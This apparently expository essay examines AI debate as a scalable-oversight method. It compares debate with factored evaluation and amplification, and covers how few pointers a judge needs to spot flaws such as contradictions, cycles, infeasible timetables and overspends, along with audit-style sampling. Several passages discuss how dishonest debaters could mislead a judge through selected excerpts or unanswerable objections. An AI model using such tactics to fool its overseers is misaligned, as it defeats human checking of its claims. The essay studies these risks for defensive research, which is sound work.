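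Getting the defender to commit to specific claims also helps somewhat with the novel. The critic claims that nothing changes. If the defender denies this, the critic can ask what changes and where. If the defender says that the heroine stops trusting her brother in chapter 15, the judge can read chapter 15. A defender who can't name any change has practically conceded.

The rules in *Debate update* also help with evidence that is correlated in unknown ways. When a debater poses a series of questions, both sides must answer each one on the assumption that the debater's earlier answers are true. For the ten papers, they would estimate how likely each paper is to mislead if all the earlier ones do. Multiplying the ten estimates gives the chance that all ten mislead, however complicated the connections between them. Bowkis and colleagues still think that existing protocols, including debate,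 handle correlated uncertainty poorly. Someone has to judge whether the tenth estimate is reasonable, which is hard without knowing the other nine papers.

Experts who can't explain themselves also benefit, because recognising a false claim is often easier than explaining a true one. An editor who can't say why the middle drags may know immediately that chapter 15 doesn't do what the defender says it does. But the judge also has to see that the defender's claim is false, and an untrained judge may not. Bowkis and colleagues expect that breaking up hard research questions will leave some smaller ones on which experts disagree. They think breaking them up is still worthwhile if people find each smaller question easier to judge correctly than the original, but they consider how often that happens an open question.

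The argument from context holds up best. However precise the commitments are, the dispute over the novel ends with the judge having to read a passage without the rest of the book. Suppose that in chapter 15 the heroine and her brother are perfectly polite to each other. This could be the new coldness the defender promised or the same good manners as in chapter 3, depending on what happens in between. The critic can demand commitments about those chapters too, but checking them means judging more passages out of context. The formal results offer little help here because they rest on the assumption that human judgements are correct, and a person may judge a lone excerpt differently than they would after reading the whole book.

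Two debaters who know the book well would probably agree about most of the context, because denying something obvious would likely lose them the debate. They could give the judge an agreed summary and argue only about the rest. With code, there might be little left to argue about, because running a line shows what it does, but debaters could agree on every event in the middle third of the novel and still disagree about whether the politeness in chapter 15 is cold.

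## The case that debate reaches flaws a fixed division of the work misses

Supporters of the more modest case for debate claim only that it exposes more global flaws than factored evaluation does for the same effort from the judge. They argue that factored evaluation misses more because somebody usually divides up the artifact before anyone knows where the trouble is. For example, 400 reviewers who each checked one module would all approve the shop's clashing rounding rules. Someone can accept that debate would catch this clash and still think it could never settle whether the politeness in chapter 15 is cold.

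### What ten groups of ten miss

Suppose a codebase has 100 modules. A manager splits them at random into ten groups of ten and gives each group to a reviewer, who reads all ten modules and notices any two that clash. Each group contains 45 pairs of modules, so the reviewers cover 450 of the codebase's 4,950 pairs, or 9%. If exactly one pair clashes, there is a 91% chance that no reviewer gets both modules. If a flaw shows up only when someone reads three particular modules together, the chance that any reviewer gets all three is less than 1%, because the reviewers cover 1,200 of 161,700 triples.

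The manager could use overlapping groups so that every pair of modules is reviewed together somewhere, but this takes many groups. Each module has to share a group with 99 others, nine at a time, so it must belong to at least 11 groups. For a hundred modules, that makes 1,100 places, or 110 groups of ten. This is a case of the Schönheim bound, which Gordon and Stinson give for groups of any size in *Coverings*. Exactly 110 groups would work only if every pair appeared together exactly once. Clement Lam ruled out that arrangement with an exhaustive computer search, so the manager needs at least 111. A simple scheme that divides the modules into 20 blocks of five and assigns a reviewer to each pair of blocks takes 190 groups.

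Covering every triple takes far more groups than covering every pair. There are 161,700 triples and each group covers 120, so the manager needs at least 1,348 groups, and the Schönheim bound raises this minimum to 1,430. With 1,430 groups, reviewers would read each module 143 times on average. For the shop's 400 modules, covering even the pairs takes at least 1,800 groups of ten.

A debater who knows about a clash needs two pointers to show it, or three if it involves a third module. But the comparison overstates debate's advantage, because it counts the reviewers' searching and leaves out the debater's. If the debater found the clash by comparing every pair, a machine has done the work instead of people. That may still be worthwhile, since human time usually costs more than machine time, but it assumes that the debater finds the clash.

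Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a lower bound that helps explain why the judge can read so little. A judge who reads 20 bits from a list fixed in advance can learn only what is in those 20 places. If each answer determines where the judge looks next, 20 readings could lead to any of about a million places, because each answer doubles the number of possible paths. In a debate, the debaters' messages steer the judge down one of these paths, and a message of 13 bits is enough to name one pair out of 4,950.

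### Better ways to divide the work

Two schemes could improve on dividing a codebase at random, but both depend on somebody guessing what will matter. The manager could give all the modules that handle money to one reviewer, who would see that two of them round differently. Or each reviewer could write a line about the conventions in each module, and a final reviewer could compare the lines. If the reviewers note date formats and error codes but nobody thinks of rounding, those lines will agree and the final reviewer will miss the conflict.

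It helps if reviewers can choose their questions as they go. Irving and colleagues compare debate with amplification, a training method that works this way. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns from the result, which lets it help with harder questions. Someone who wants to know whether the shop's invoices always match its accounts might first ask which modules change an amount of money, and then ask what each of those modules does with half a cent. The second question depends on the answer to the first, so nobody has to decide how to divide the work beforehand.

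In the idealised theory, questioning that lets reviewers follow up on what they learn is as powerful as debate. Complexity theorists can define PSPACE through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Supporters of debate therefore can't claim that it reaches flaws every method of decomposition misses. Their case is strongest against a fixed division of the work and weakens as reviewers gain more freedom to follow up.

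Irving and colleagues illustrate a remaining difference between debate and amplification with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other can win by naming somewhere better. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because a debater who opens with anything else will lose. With amplification, the natural approach is a knockout tournament, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 destinations.

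The same difference matters when good questions are hard to think of. In basic amplification, the system learns to ask the questions that people would ask, so if no person would think of half a cent, the system may not either. A debater has a reason to look for any question that weakens the opponent's case, even one no person would think of. But Irving and colleagues point out that amplification gains the same advantage if its developers train the questioner as an adversary of the system that answers. This suggests that the benefit comes from having a well-informed opponent choose the questions, which other methods can also do.

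### Finding a decomposition and checking one

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew a distinction that helps here, in a comment on Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into parts small enough for one person to handle. Shah separated two versions of it:

- **Strong:** for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or break it into smaller questions and combine their answers into the right one.
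- **Weak:** for any question with a correct answer, there is some tree of smaller questions that supports that answer. A person can check each answer at the bottom of the tree, and can check every answer higher up on the assumption that the ones directly below it are right. The person also never accepts a wrong answer when the answers below it are correct.

For the shop, the strong version requires the judge to come up with the question about half a cent. In the weak version, a debater says that one module turns $2.125 into $2.13, that the other turns it into $2.12, and that the records will therefore disagree. The judge only has to check the two modules and see that the conclusion follows.

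According to Shah, amplification relies on the strong version because people do the splitting during training. Debate needs only the weak version, provided the debaters are capable enough to find the tree, so it requires less of the human and more of the AI. Shah also noted that someone could in principle get from the weak version to the strong one by trying every possible tree, so the two differ only if the time spent searching matters. For an artifact the size of a codebase, that time clearly matters.

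Some judges may be unable to meet even the weak version's conditions. The judge of the novel could receive a true account of every event in the middle third and still wrongly conclude that the politeness in chapter 15 is cold. The last condition in the weak version would then fail, and more capable debaters wouldn't necessarily fix that. This is one reason to expect debate to catch more flaws than factored evaluation, but not all of them.

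### Bad objections and their answers

The philosophical argument for debate's wider reach begins with Armstrong (2019), who asked in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* whether a world could be terrible by our own standards without anyone being able to explain to us what was wrong with it. He thought this was close to impossible by definition, because our values come from us. A trustworthy AI could at least say which value the world violated and how that value followed from what we care about.

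A comment on Armstrong's post gave bad art as a counterexample, because the commenter knew that some works were bad but couldn't explain why in formal language. The slack novel is much the same case. By Armstrong's argument, the novel's critic does have something to say, perhaps that readers value forward movement and the middle third has none, but the judge would still have to read the book to check.

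Demski's case for debate starts from Armstrong's premise and doesn't assume factored cognition. He first assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. That isn't enough to make an AI critic useful, because a clever critic might find a convincing objection to anything. So he also assumes that every bad objection has a defeater, every bad reply to an objection has one, and so on.

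In his example, someone has found $100, and an AI suggests buying a kitten. A second AI objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts, and the second concedes.

In the shop example, the argument doesn't depend on how anyone has divided the code. The defender might answer the rounding objection by pointing to a module that converts the amounts in between. If that module runs only for refunds, the opponent can point to the line that shows this. Each reply can cite any part of the codebase, and the judge looks only at the parts the debaters cite.

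Demski thinks this argument most naturally covers problems like those in NP, which have short witnesses, and he does not claim that it reaches everything in PSPACE. His judge assesses each statement on its merits and doesn't assume that either debater is honest. The rounding clash has a short witness, so it fits. The halving game for the clinic's budget fits less well, because its judge accepts subtotals that nobody has challenged. Demski finds it strange for judges to trust such claims, especially early in training, when the debaters may often be dishonest.

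Shah mainly objected that, for debate to favour honesty, true statements must sometimes have no convincing defeater. If a debater can always persuade the judge against the previous statement, true or false, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. The debate may never end, or the last speaker may win, and no way of scoring the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski accepted this but suggested that training might still favour honesty if convincing false objections are harder to find than true ones, which is a much less certain basis than the claim that every bad argument has an answer.

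Scoring was also difficult. Demski had proposed that a debater lose two points for a statement the opponent apparently defeats, and that the opponent gain one. He wanted debaters to concede when beaten instead of arguing on in the hope of getting the last word. But under this rule an honest debater who exposes a lie gains one point and then loses two if the liar's next reply fools the judge. Exposing the lie raises the debater's expected score only if the chance of the judge being fooled is below 50%. Shah pointed out that the honest debater might therefore stay silent, and Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

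### When an opponent chooses the excerpts

With a fixed division, the ten reviewers at least read all 100 modules between them, and they may catch ordinary bugs that nobody suspected. The judge in a debate might read only two modules, and since one good objection is enough to win, the opponent has no reason to list the other flaws. The judge also cannot estimate how common flaws are from passages the debaters picked, because that would take something like random sampling.

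The selection can also mislead the judge about the point in dispute. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this with a simple model in which the world is a long list of features. Each debater reveals one feature per round, and an ideally rational judge then works out the most likely answer from the revealed features, without considering why the debaters chose them. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the judge reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features whatever the other does. If it depends on more, the judge's error can be large.

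In this model, exposing a clash between two rounding rules takes only two rounds, however hard the other side tries to distract the judge. But with the row of a thousand switches, each as likely to be on as off, the judge learns nothing about the answer until the debaters have revealed every switch. The halving game would settle the answer in ten rounds, but debaters would have to make claims about half the row, and in this model they can only reveal single features. So the freedom to choose which features to reveal explains only part of what debate can do, and the rest comes from claims that the opponent can challenge.

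The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues shows the same thing on a small scale. In the four-pixel version, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 59.7% when it didn't.

Even with the commitment, some lies were easy, particularly passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues blame a rule that let debaters reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A critic of the shop's code faces a similar problem if the defender says only that the amounts are converted somewhere along the way. The critic can't point to a conversion that doesn't exist, so they have to make the defender say which module does it.

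## Which whole-artifact flaws can be shown with a few pointers

A critic can show that at least one switch in a row of a thousand is on by pointing to one switch, but must point to all thousand to show that every switch is off. Complexity theorists call the fewest places a judge must see to be sure of a verdict its certificate complexity. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) counts a judge as sure only if any artifact with the same contents in those places must get the same verdict. It takes the worst case for each verdict separately, so the certificate complexity is 1 for "some switch is on" and 1,000 for "no switch is on". Proving whether the number of switches on is odd or even also takes all 1,000.

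Debaters can save the judge many of these look-ups. Suppose a company plans to staff 20 clinics with 20 people each, and every clinic must have someone trained in first aid. A critic can prove that the plan breaks this rule by pointing to all 20 people at one clinic, and the planner can prove that it follows the rule by pointing to one trained person at each clinic. Either proof takes 20 pointers, but a judge working alone may have to check all 400 people. Buhrman and de Wolf show that a judge who can choose each look-up after seeing the last one never needs more look-ups than the product of the two certificate complexities, here 20 times 20, and that rules of this form reach that limit.

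With two debaters, the judge checks only one person's record. The critic names a clinic where it claims nobody has the training, and the planner answers by naming someone there who does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one check is enough for any condition built from "and" and "or". The two sides take turns choosing which branch of the condition to follow, and the judge reads their choices and the one fact they reach. If the condition has d levels with two branches at each, the judge reads at most d + 1 bits. Here that is 11 bits, with five to pick the clinic, five to pick the person and one for the answer. The planner doesn't have to prove anything about the other 19 clinics, because the critic could have chosen any of them.

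How many pointers a flaw needs therefore depends partly on who has to produce them.

### Contradictions, omissions and cycles

A critic can show a contradiction between two passages with two pointers. If the heroine of the novel is an only child in chapter 2 and visits her sister in chapter 30, the critic quotes both lines. Strictly, the two quotes aren't a certificate, because a passage elsewhere could reconcile them, as with the shop's rounding rules. In a debate, the author has to point to that passage, perhaps a line in chapter 12 where her father admits to having a second family.

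When a critic claims that something is missing, the author has to produce all the evidence. A critic might claim that no step in the clinic plan arranges to dispose of used needles. Confirming this would mean reading all 500 steps, but if the critic is wrong, the author can point to the step that does it. If the author points to a step that covers only ordinary bin collection, the judge can see that it doesn't answer the claim.

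If the author points to nothing, the judge can only infer that the step is missing, on the grounds that someone who knows the plan and wants to win would have pointed to it. The inference is weaker for a million lines of code that nobody has read in full, because the author may not know where to look. It also assumes that the missing item would be in one place. Suppose the critic says that the plan never teaches the staff to use the new records system, but the plan does this gradually over forty steps. No single pointer would refute the critic's claim.

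Showing a dependency cycle takes one pointer for each link. Hiring a pharmacist may have to wait for a drug licence, which has to wait for an inspection, which can't happen until the clinic has a pharmacist. Three pointers prove that this part of the plan can never start. A cycle of 300 steps would need 300 pointers.

Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, explains why small excerpts don't reveal a long loop. A point on a loop and a point in the middle of a line both have one neighbour on each side, so someone who sees only a point and its neighbours can't tell which it is. Labelling every point with its distance from one end of the line solves this. Each point between the ends of a line then has one neighbour labelled one lower and one labelled one higher, but on a loop at least one point fails this check, whatever the labels.

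Start dates similarly make a circular dependency in a plan easier to show. Once the planner has given every step a start date, the earliest step in any cycle has to wait for a step that starts at the same time or later. The critic only has to point to those two steps, however long the cycle is.

### Requirements that cannot all be met

Suppose the clinic has 100 square metres of floor space. The treatment rooms need at least 60, the waiting room at least 20 and the storage room at least 30, which adds up to 110. The floor limit and the three minimums can't all be met, but any three of these four requirements can. Without the storage minimum, for example, the rest would fit. So the critic needs four pointers, one for each requirement.

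If a plan's requirements on three quantities like these can't all be met, Helly's theorem guarantees that four or fewer of them already conflict, however many the plan contains. The theorem applies to convex requirements, meaning that if two settings satisfy a requirement, every setting between them does too. Minimums, maximums and budgets are all convex. Amenta, De Loera and Soberón (2015) give the general form in *Helly's Theorem*. If a finite list of convex requirements on d continuously varying quantities can't all be met, then d + 1 or fewer of them already conflict.

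A plan with 2,000 requirements on three quantities has about 665 billion sets of four requirements, far too many to give to separate reviewers. A critic has to name only one conflicting set, and if the requirements are linear, ordinary optimisation software can find it. When each requirement sets a separate range for each quantity, the critic needs only two pointers, because any conflict must include two ranges for the same quantity that don't overlap. Helly's theorem is much less useful when many quantities can vary. With 500 start dates to choose, it guarantees only that any conflict can be shown with at most 501 requirements.

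Requiring whole numbers can make the witness much longer. Suppose a clinic has four rules for hiring doctors and nurses: hire at least one person, at most one person, no more doctors than nurses, and no more nurses than doctors. The clinic can obey any three of these rules: it can hire no one if the first is dropped, one of each if the second is dropped, one doctor if the third is dropped, and one nurse if the fourth is dropped. To obey all four, it would have to hire half a doctor and half a nurse, so a witness to the conflict must include all four rules.

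If fractions were allowed, two quantities would never need more than three pointers, but here the critic needs four. Doignon's theorem, which Amenta and colleagues also describe, sets the limit for d whole-number quantities at 2^d. For ten quantities that is 1,024, compared with 11 if they could vary continuously. For example, ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, and each of 1,024 requirements might rule out a different one. If the critic leaves out any requirement, one combination survives. When a plan mixes d continuous quantities with k whole-number ones, the limit is (d + 1) × 2^k. These are worst cases, and a particular plan may need only two pointers because two of its requirements contradict each other.

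Without convexity, even a conflict over a single quantity can need a long witness. Suppose nine people want to meet at one of nine times, and each of them is busy at a different one. Any eight could meet at the time when the ninth is busy, so the critic has to point to all nine diaries to show that no time works for everyone.

### Timetables that look feasible in every excerpt

A planner wants to fit 501 appointments into two time slots. Two appointments conflict if they need the same nurse or room, so they can't share a slot. Each appointment conflicts with the next, and the last conflicts with the first. Alternating between the slots works until the last appointment, which conflicts with one appointment in each slot. If the planner drops any one appointment, the other 500 fit. The judge therefore has to see all 501 to be sure that two slots aren't enough.

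In mathematics this is a graph-colouring problem. The appointments are points, lines join the ones that conflict, and the colours are time slots, so two points joined by a line need different colours. *Graph Theory and Probability* (Erdős, 1959) proved that for any number of colours and any length k, some graph needs more than that many colours but contains no circuit of k or fewer lines. Any excerpt of k points from that graph therefore has no circuits, so two colours are enough for the excerpt, however many the whole graph needs.

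His argument uses random graphs:

1. Take n points and draw n^(1+ε) lines between them at random, where ε is a small positive number.
2. For large n, almost every such graph has fewer than n/k circuits of length k or less. Deleting every line in those circuits removes fewer than n lines.
3. In almost every such graph, each group of about n^(1−η) points has more than n lines inside it, where η is a positive number smaller than half of ε. After the deletions each group still contains a line, so its points can't all have the same colour.
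4. Each colour therefore covers fewer than n^(1−η) points, and the graph needs more than n^η colours. That number grows without limit as n does.

Every short excerpt of a timetable can fit into two slots even if the whole timetable needs a hundred. Longer excerpts don't necessarily reveal the problem. Slots correspond to colours in a graph, and in *On Circuits and Subgraphs of Chromatic Graphs* (1962), Erdős proved that for any number of colours there are graphs that need that many, although every part up to a fixed fraction of the whole needs at most three. For such timetables, the number of pointers needed to show that three slots aren't enough grows in proportion to the size of the timetable.

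Removing small conflicts may not solve the problem either. *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers* (2026) shows that every graph needing infinitely many colours contains a part that also needs infinitely many but has no short odd circuits. The ring of 501 failed because it was an odd circuit, and without short ones, any small excerpt from that part needs only two colours.

But these theorems guarantee such examples only among enormous timetables. A bound given in *Growth of girth in graphs with fixed chromatic number* implies that about 10^48 appointments are enough for a timetable that needs four slots even though every excerpt of fewer than 20 appointments needs at most two, but particular examples can be much smaller. In Erdős's 1962 proof, the fixed fraction is below one in a million, though he noted that it could easily be larger. An ordinary timetable may well fail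 for a simpler reason, such as five appointments that need the same room when there are only four slots.

Even the worst of these timetables is easy to refute if the judge makes the planner commit to a slot for every appointment. If the timetable is impossible, every assignment puts at least two conflicting appointments in the same slot. The critic can find such a pair by going through the list, and the judge then looks up only those two appointments. As *Decreasing verification radius in local certification* (2024) points out, the labels can be very short, since each one only has to name a colour, which here is a slot. With eight slots, each label takes three bits.

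The same approach works for the ten whole-number quantities. Once the planner gives a value for each, the critic can point to one requirement those values break, instead of 1,024 requirements that conflict.

### Who has to find the timetable

A commitment can be easy to check but extremely hard to make. Suppose a dishonest critic claims that no three-slot timetable exists, when one does. The honest planner can refute this by writing one out. A planner who built the plan around such a timetable already has it, but otherwise finding one may take an impractical amount of work.

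Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, proved that finding a timetable with any fixed number of slots is NP-hard, even when three slots are enough. Earlier proofs had covered only up to five slots. A fast method would also solve every problem in NP quickly, which most complexity theorists think is impossible. So allowing the planner fifty slots instead of three, say, doesn't make the worst cases easy.

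Deguchi, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) report in *An O(n^0.1537)-Coloring Algorithm for 3-Colorable Graphs* that the fastest known exact method for three colours takes time proportional to roughly 1.3289^n, or about two trillion steps for 100 appointments and more than 10^61 for 500. Their own fast method finds a valid colouring with high probability, but the number of colours can grow as n^0.1537. These are worst-case figures, and they note that a fast method already exists for random 3-colourable graphs.

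If no timetable exists, an honest critic can wait for the planner to propose one and point to a clash. Proving that none exists is much harder without a planner to answer. In local certification, each point receives a label and checks it only against its neighbours' labels. For three slots, two bits per point are enough to prove that a timetable exists. To prove that none exists for n points, the labels need at least about n²/log n bits, and *Reductions in local certification* (2025) extends this bound to every larger fixed number of slots. A complete list of which pairs conflict takes only about n²/2 bits, so each point needs a label nearly as long as a description of the whole problem.

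The judge therefore has to decide who loses when neither side can produce evidence. If the planner loses, a dishonest critic can win by denying that a timetable exists whenever one is too hard to find. If the critic loses, a dishonest planner can insist that a timetable exists without writing it out. Requiring planners to submit a timetable with the plan avoids both problems, because they then have to find one before anyone has to defend it.

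### Tedium, drift and gradual duplication

There is no known way to show that a novel is slack by pointing to a few scenes. Proving that no such way exists would require showing that any few scenes from a slack novel could also belong to a good one. That is plausible but has not been shown.

An agreed rule about what must change for a book's characters would alter how tedium is classified, because the author would have to list the changes and the critic could point to one that never happens. The rule would have to match the judgement of people who had read the whole book. An experiment could test this by comparing their verdicts with those of judges who saw only the list and the disputed passages. If the verdicts agreed closely, the excerpts would be good evidence of tedium, but still not a certificate in the strict sense, because the rule could have exceptions.

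Drift is sometimes easier to show. Programmers might copy the error handling for each new module of the shop's code from the previous module, changing it slightly each time. Neighbouring modules look consistent, but the first and last do not. If the team requires all modules to handle errors in the same way, the critic can show the contradiction with two pointers, one to each of those modules. Without that requirement, the later versions may just be better. Characters in a novel are supposed to change, so comparing the first and last chapters can't by itself show that a change was a mistake.

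Gradual duplication raises a similar problem. Two pointers can show that two helper functions do the same thing, and running both on the same inputs may settle any doubt. But to show that duplication has made the whole codebase hard to maintain, the critic needs many such pairs, and the judge needs some idea of how many are too many. If the team set a limit on the share of duplicated code, the dispute would be about the total amount of duplication, and sampling might settle it.

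The table gives the number of pointers in the worst case, where n is the number of places in the artifact.

| Type of flaw | Witness | Number of pointers | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The two passages | 2, plus any needed to answer a reply | Critic; the author must point to anything that reconciles them |
| Omission | The whole artifact; the item itself refutes the claim | n to confirm, 1 to refute if the item is in one place | Author |
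| Dependency cycle | Every link in the cycle | The length of the cycle; 2 once every step has a date | Critic, after the planner sets any dates |
| Conflicting separate ranges | Two ranges that don't overlap | 2 | Critic |
| Conflicting convex requirements on d continuous quantities | A set of requirements that already conflict | Up to d + 1 | Critic |
| Conflicting convex requirements on d whole-number quantities | A set of requirements that already conflict | Up to 2^d; 1 once the planner names the numbers | Critic, after the planner names any numbers |
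| Impossible timetable, full assignment given | Two conflicting appointments in the same slot | 2 | Planner makes the assignment, critic finds the clash |
| Impossible timetable, no assignment given | A set of appointments that can't fit | Can grow in proportion to n | Critic |
| False claim that no timetable exists | A complete, valid assignment | All n appointments, unless the critic must name a clash | Planner, who may face a very hard search |
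| Overspend in the clinic plan | Enough individual costs to exceed the budget | At least 201 of 500; far fewer with committed subtotals | Critic |
| Tedium, drift or gradual duplication, with no agreed rule | No short witness known | Unknown | Unclear until there is an agreed rule |

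## Contesting claims about totals and averages by sampling

Suppose a critic claims that most of a codebase's 1,000 modules are poorly documented. To prove this by example, the critic would have to show the judge 501 poorly documented modules, and the author would need 500 acceptable ones to refute it. The judge doesn't have time to read nearly that many. But if the judge only needs to be nearly sure, it may be enough to read a few dozen modules picked at random rather than by either debater.

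### Examples that a critic picks

If the critic picks five bad modules to show the judge, the judge learns only that the codebase has at least five, because the critic could do this just as easily with five bad modules as with 900. If the judge instead draws five modules at random and all of them are bad, the evidence is much stronger, even if they are the same five. A random draw would give this result only about 3% of the time if half the modules were bad, and less often if fewer were.

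A judge can partly correct for this by being strict about which examples count. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a debate about five equally important aspects, each of which favours one side. The judge wants to side with whoever has the majority but has time to hear only two aspects, and the debaters can't lie about them. A judge who hears one debater and accepts any two favourable aspects gets 10 of the 32 possible cases wrong, because a debater with only two favourable aspects can still win.

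The judge can reduce the number of errors to four by dividing the aspects beforehand into a group of three and a group of two, and demanding two examples from the same group. A debater with a real majority can always meet this demand. If the other debater can reply, and the judge fixes in advance which replies defeat which arguments, the number of errors falls to three, the lowest possible with two arguments.

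This works less well for large artifacts. With five pointers and 1,000 modules, the judge could divide the modules into 125 groups of eight and demand five bad modules from one group. If 501 modules are bad, some group must contain at least five. But if only 250 are bad, scattered at random, the chance that some group contains at least five is still about 97%.

### Drawing items after the claims are fixed

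Financial auditors often have to judge a list that is too long to check in full. They fix the list of items, examine a random sample and work out how large the error in the whole list could be. They draw the sample only after the company has committed to its figures, because a company that knew which items would be examined could make only those accurate. Similarly, an author who knew which modules the judge would read could document only those.

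If a share p of the items is defective, each random draw misses the defects with probability 1 − p, so n draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 300 draws, the judge has a 95% chance of finding a defect that affects 1% of the items. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, gives a similar example in which finding no deviations in 60 items can support the conclusion that the deviation rate is below 5%. It also notes that the length of the list has almost no effect on the sample size needed unless the list is very short. So 300 draws work about as well for a million modules as for 10,000.

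Sampling is good for finding common defects but nearly useless for rare ones. If only one of 10,000 items is flawed, 300 random draws have a 3% chance of finding it, and the judge would have to read 9,500 items for a 95% chance. The shop's clashing rounding rules are even harder to find this way, because they involve one pair of modules out of 79,800. Checking 300 random pairs would catch the clash about 0.4% of the time, whereas a debater who knows about it only has to point to the two modules.

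### A stopping rule from election audits

The claim that most modules are bad has the same form as an election result. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) shows that the results of many voting systems can be expressed as claims that the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half. For the modules, the list would have a 1 for every bad module and a 0 for every good one.

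In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is at most the risk limit, which is set beforehand. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that officials can also switch to a full count at any time without increasing this risk.

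Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, gives a particularly simple stopping rule. For the codebase, let a be the number of bad modules drawn so far and b the number of good ones. The judge accepts the critic's claim as soon as

a − b > β√(a + b)

where β depends on the length of the list and the risk limit. For 1,000 items and a 5% limit, β is about 2.55. After 50 draws the threshold is therefore about 18. If 35 of the modules were bad and 15 good, the difference would be 20 and the judge could stop. If 30 were bad and 20 good, the judge would have to keep drawing.

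A judge who checks after every draw has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak, so β must be larger than for a single check. Rivest simulated a million tied elections for each list length and chose β so that only the permitted share of them ever exceeded it.

The expected number of draws is roughly β²/m², where m is the margin. If 70% of the modules are bad, the margin is 40 percentage points and the judge needs about 40 draws. At 60%, the judge needs about 160. At 51%, the formula gives more than 16,000, so the judge would usually have to read all 1,000 modules.

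For an election with 50,000 ballots, a 60–40 result and a 10% risk limit, Rivest found that this rule needed 143 ballots on average. *BRAVO*, an older method from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), needed 119. They calculated that across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, the median expected sample was only 307 ballots. But BRAVO tests whether the ballots look more like the reported result or a tie. If officials reported 70–30 when the truth was 60–40, the audit would probably lead to a full count, even though they had named the right winner. Similarly, a critic who exaggerated could make the judge do a lot of reading.

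### Why committed verdicts save work

The judge needs fewer draws if the critic first commits to a verdict on every module. Some voting machines do something similar by recording how they read each ballot. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* gives an example with 20,000 ballot cards, a lead of 1,000 votes and a 5% risk limit. Auditors would examine about 2,300 cards on average without individual records, but only about 125 with an accurate record for every card.

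The detection formula shows why. Misreading one card can change the lead by at most two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 500 cards, or 2.5%, for the reported winner not to have won. If they had, 125 random draws would miss every misread card only about 4% of the time. The auditors therefore only have to check that errors are rare, rather than estimate how people voted.

Having individual ballot records helps more when the result is closer. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) reports that halving the margin roughly quadruples the required sample size without these records but only doubles it with them.

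### When some items matter more than others

Giving every item an equal chance of selection can be a poor way to check a sum of money. Suppose the shop's books list 1,000 unpaid invoices worth $1 million in total, and one invoice for $50,000 is fictitious. An auditor who draws 60 invoices at random has only a 6% chance of drawing the fictitious one. If the auditor instead draws 60 dollars at random from the $1 million and checks the invoice each belongs to, the chance is 95%, because the fictitious invoice accounts for 5% of the dollars.

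Auditors call this monetary-unit sampling. The PCAOB lists the general method, selection with probability proportional to size, among its random-based methods. It also tells auditors to use their judgement to choose items to examine individually, such as any that could contain a material error by themselves.

Drawing dollars works much better for detecting amounts that are too high than amounts that are too low. The clinic's planner wants its costs to look small, but a step listed at $100 is less likely to be drawn than one listed at its true cost of $2,300, and a step left out of the plan can't be drawn at all. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items won't reveal missing ones, and suggests drawing from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents to check for unrecorded sales. The judge might draw from suppliers' quotes or the activities that the clinic's licence requires,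 then look for each item drawn in the plan.

### A debate over randomly drawn items

These methods could be turned into a debate about the 1,000 modules:

1. The debaters argue about what counts as a module and what counts as poor documentation, and the judge settles both questions.
2. Each debater commits to a verdict on every module.
3. The judge draws modules using random numbers that neither debater can predict or influence.
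4. If the debaters disagree about one of these modules, they debate it and the judge decides.
5. The judge continues until the results cross the threshold of a stopping rule.

The judge can save more work by sampling only the disputed modules. Suppose the critic calls 600 modules bad and the author accepts 450 of these. The critic then needs to be right about at least 51 of the remaining 150. If the critic were right about only 50, three modules drawn at random from the 150 would all turn out to be bad less than 4% of the time. Checking three modules could therefore be enough to settle a claim that would take 501 pointers to prove. This would miss modules that both debaters misjudge, so the judge should also sample some of the undisputed ones.

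The debaters can dispute the list itself, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If 600 of the 1,000 modules are bad, the author could split one well-documented module into 300 tiny ones, and the share of bad modules would fall from 60% to 46%. The critic might reply that the judge should sample lines of code instead of modules.

Election auditors are careful about the sampling frame, which is the list of ballots they draw from. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in this list can invalidate an audit if they are about as large as the margin. Officials usually avoid this by counting the ballots in every batch by hand, which takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in the paper's model for large states at moderate margins. Fuller and colleagues propose comparing the machines' counts with rough estimates, perhaps from weighing the ballots, and then counting a random selection of batches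 by hand. For one type of audit in California, at a 3% margin, this would make the audit about 438 times faster. Debaters may be able to check a list of modules with even less work, because a critic who knows the codebase can expose an omission by pointing to one file that isn't on the list.

Sometimes the judge will draw an item that nobody can produce. The PCAOB ordinarily counts an item as a failure if auditors can't test it for compliance, and Stark counts missing ballots in the way least favourable to the reported winner. In a debate, a missing item could count against whoever was responsible for supplying it, so that a debater wouldn't benefit from losing the evidence.

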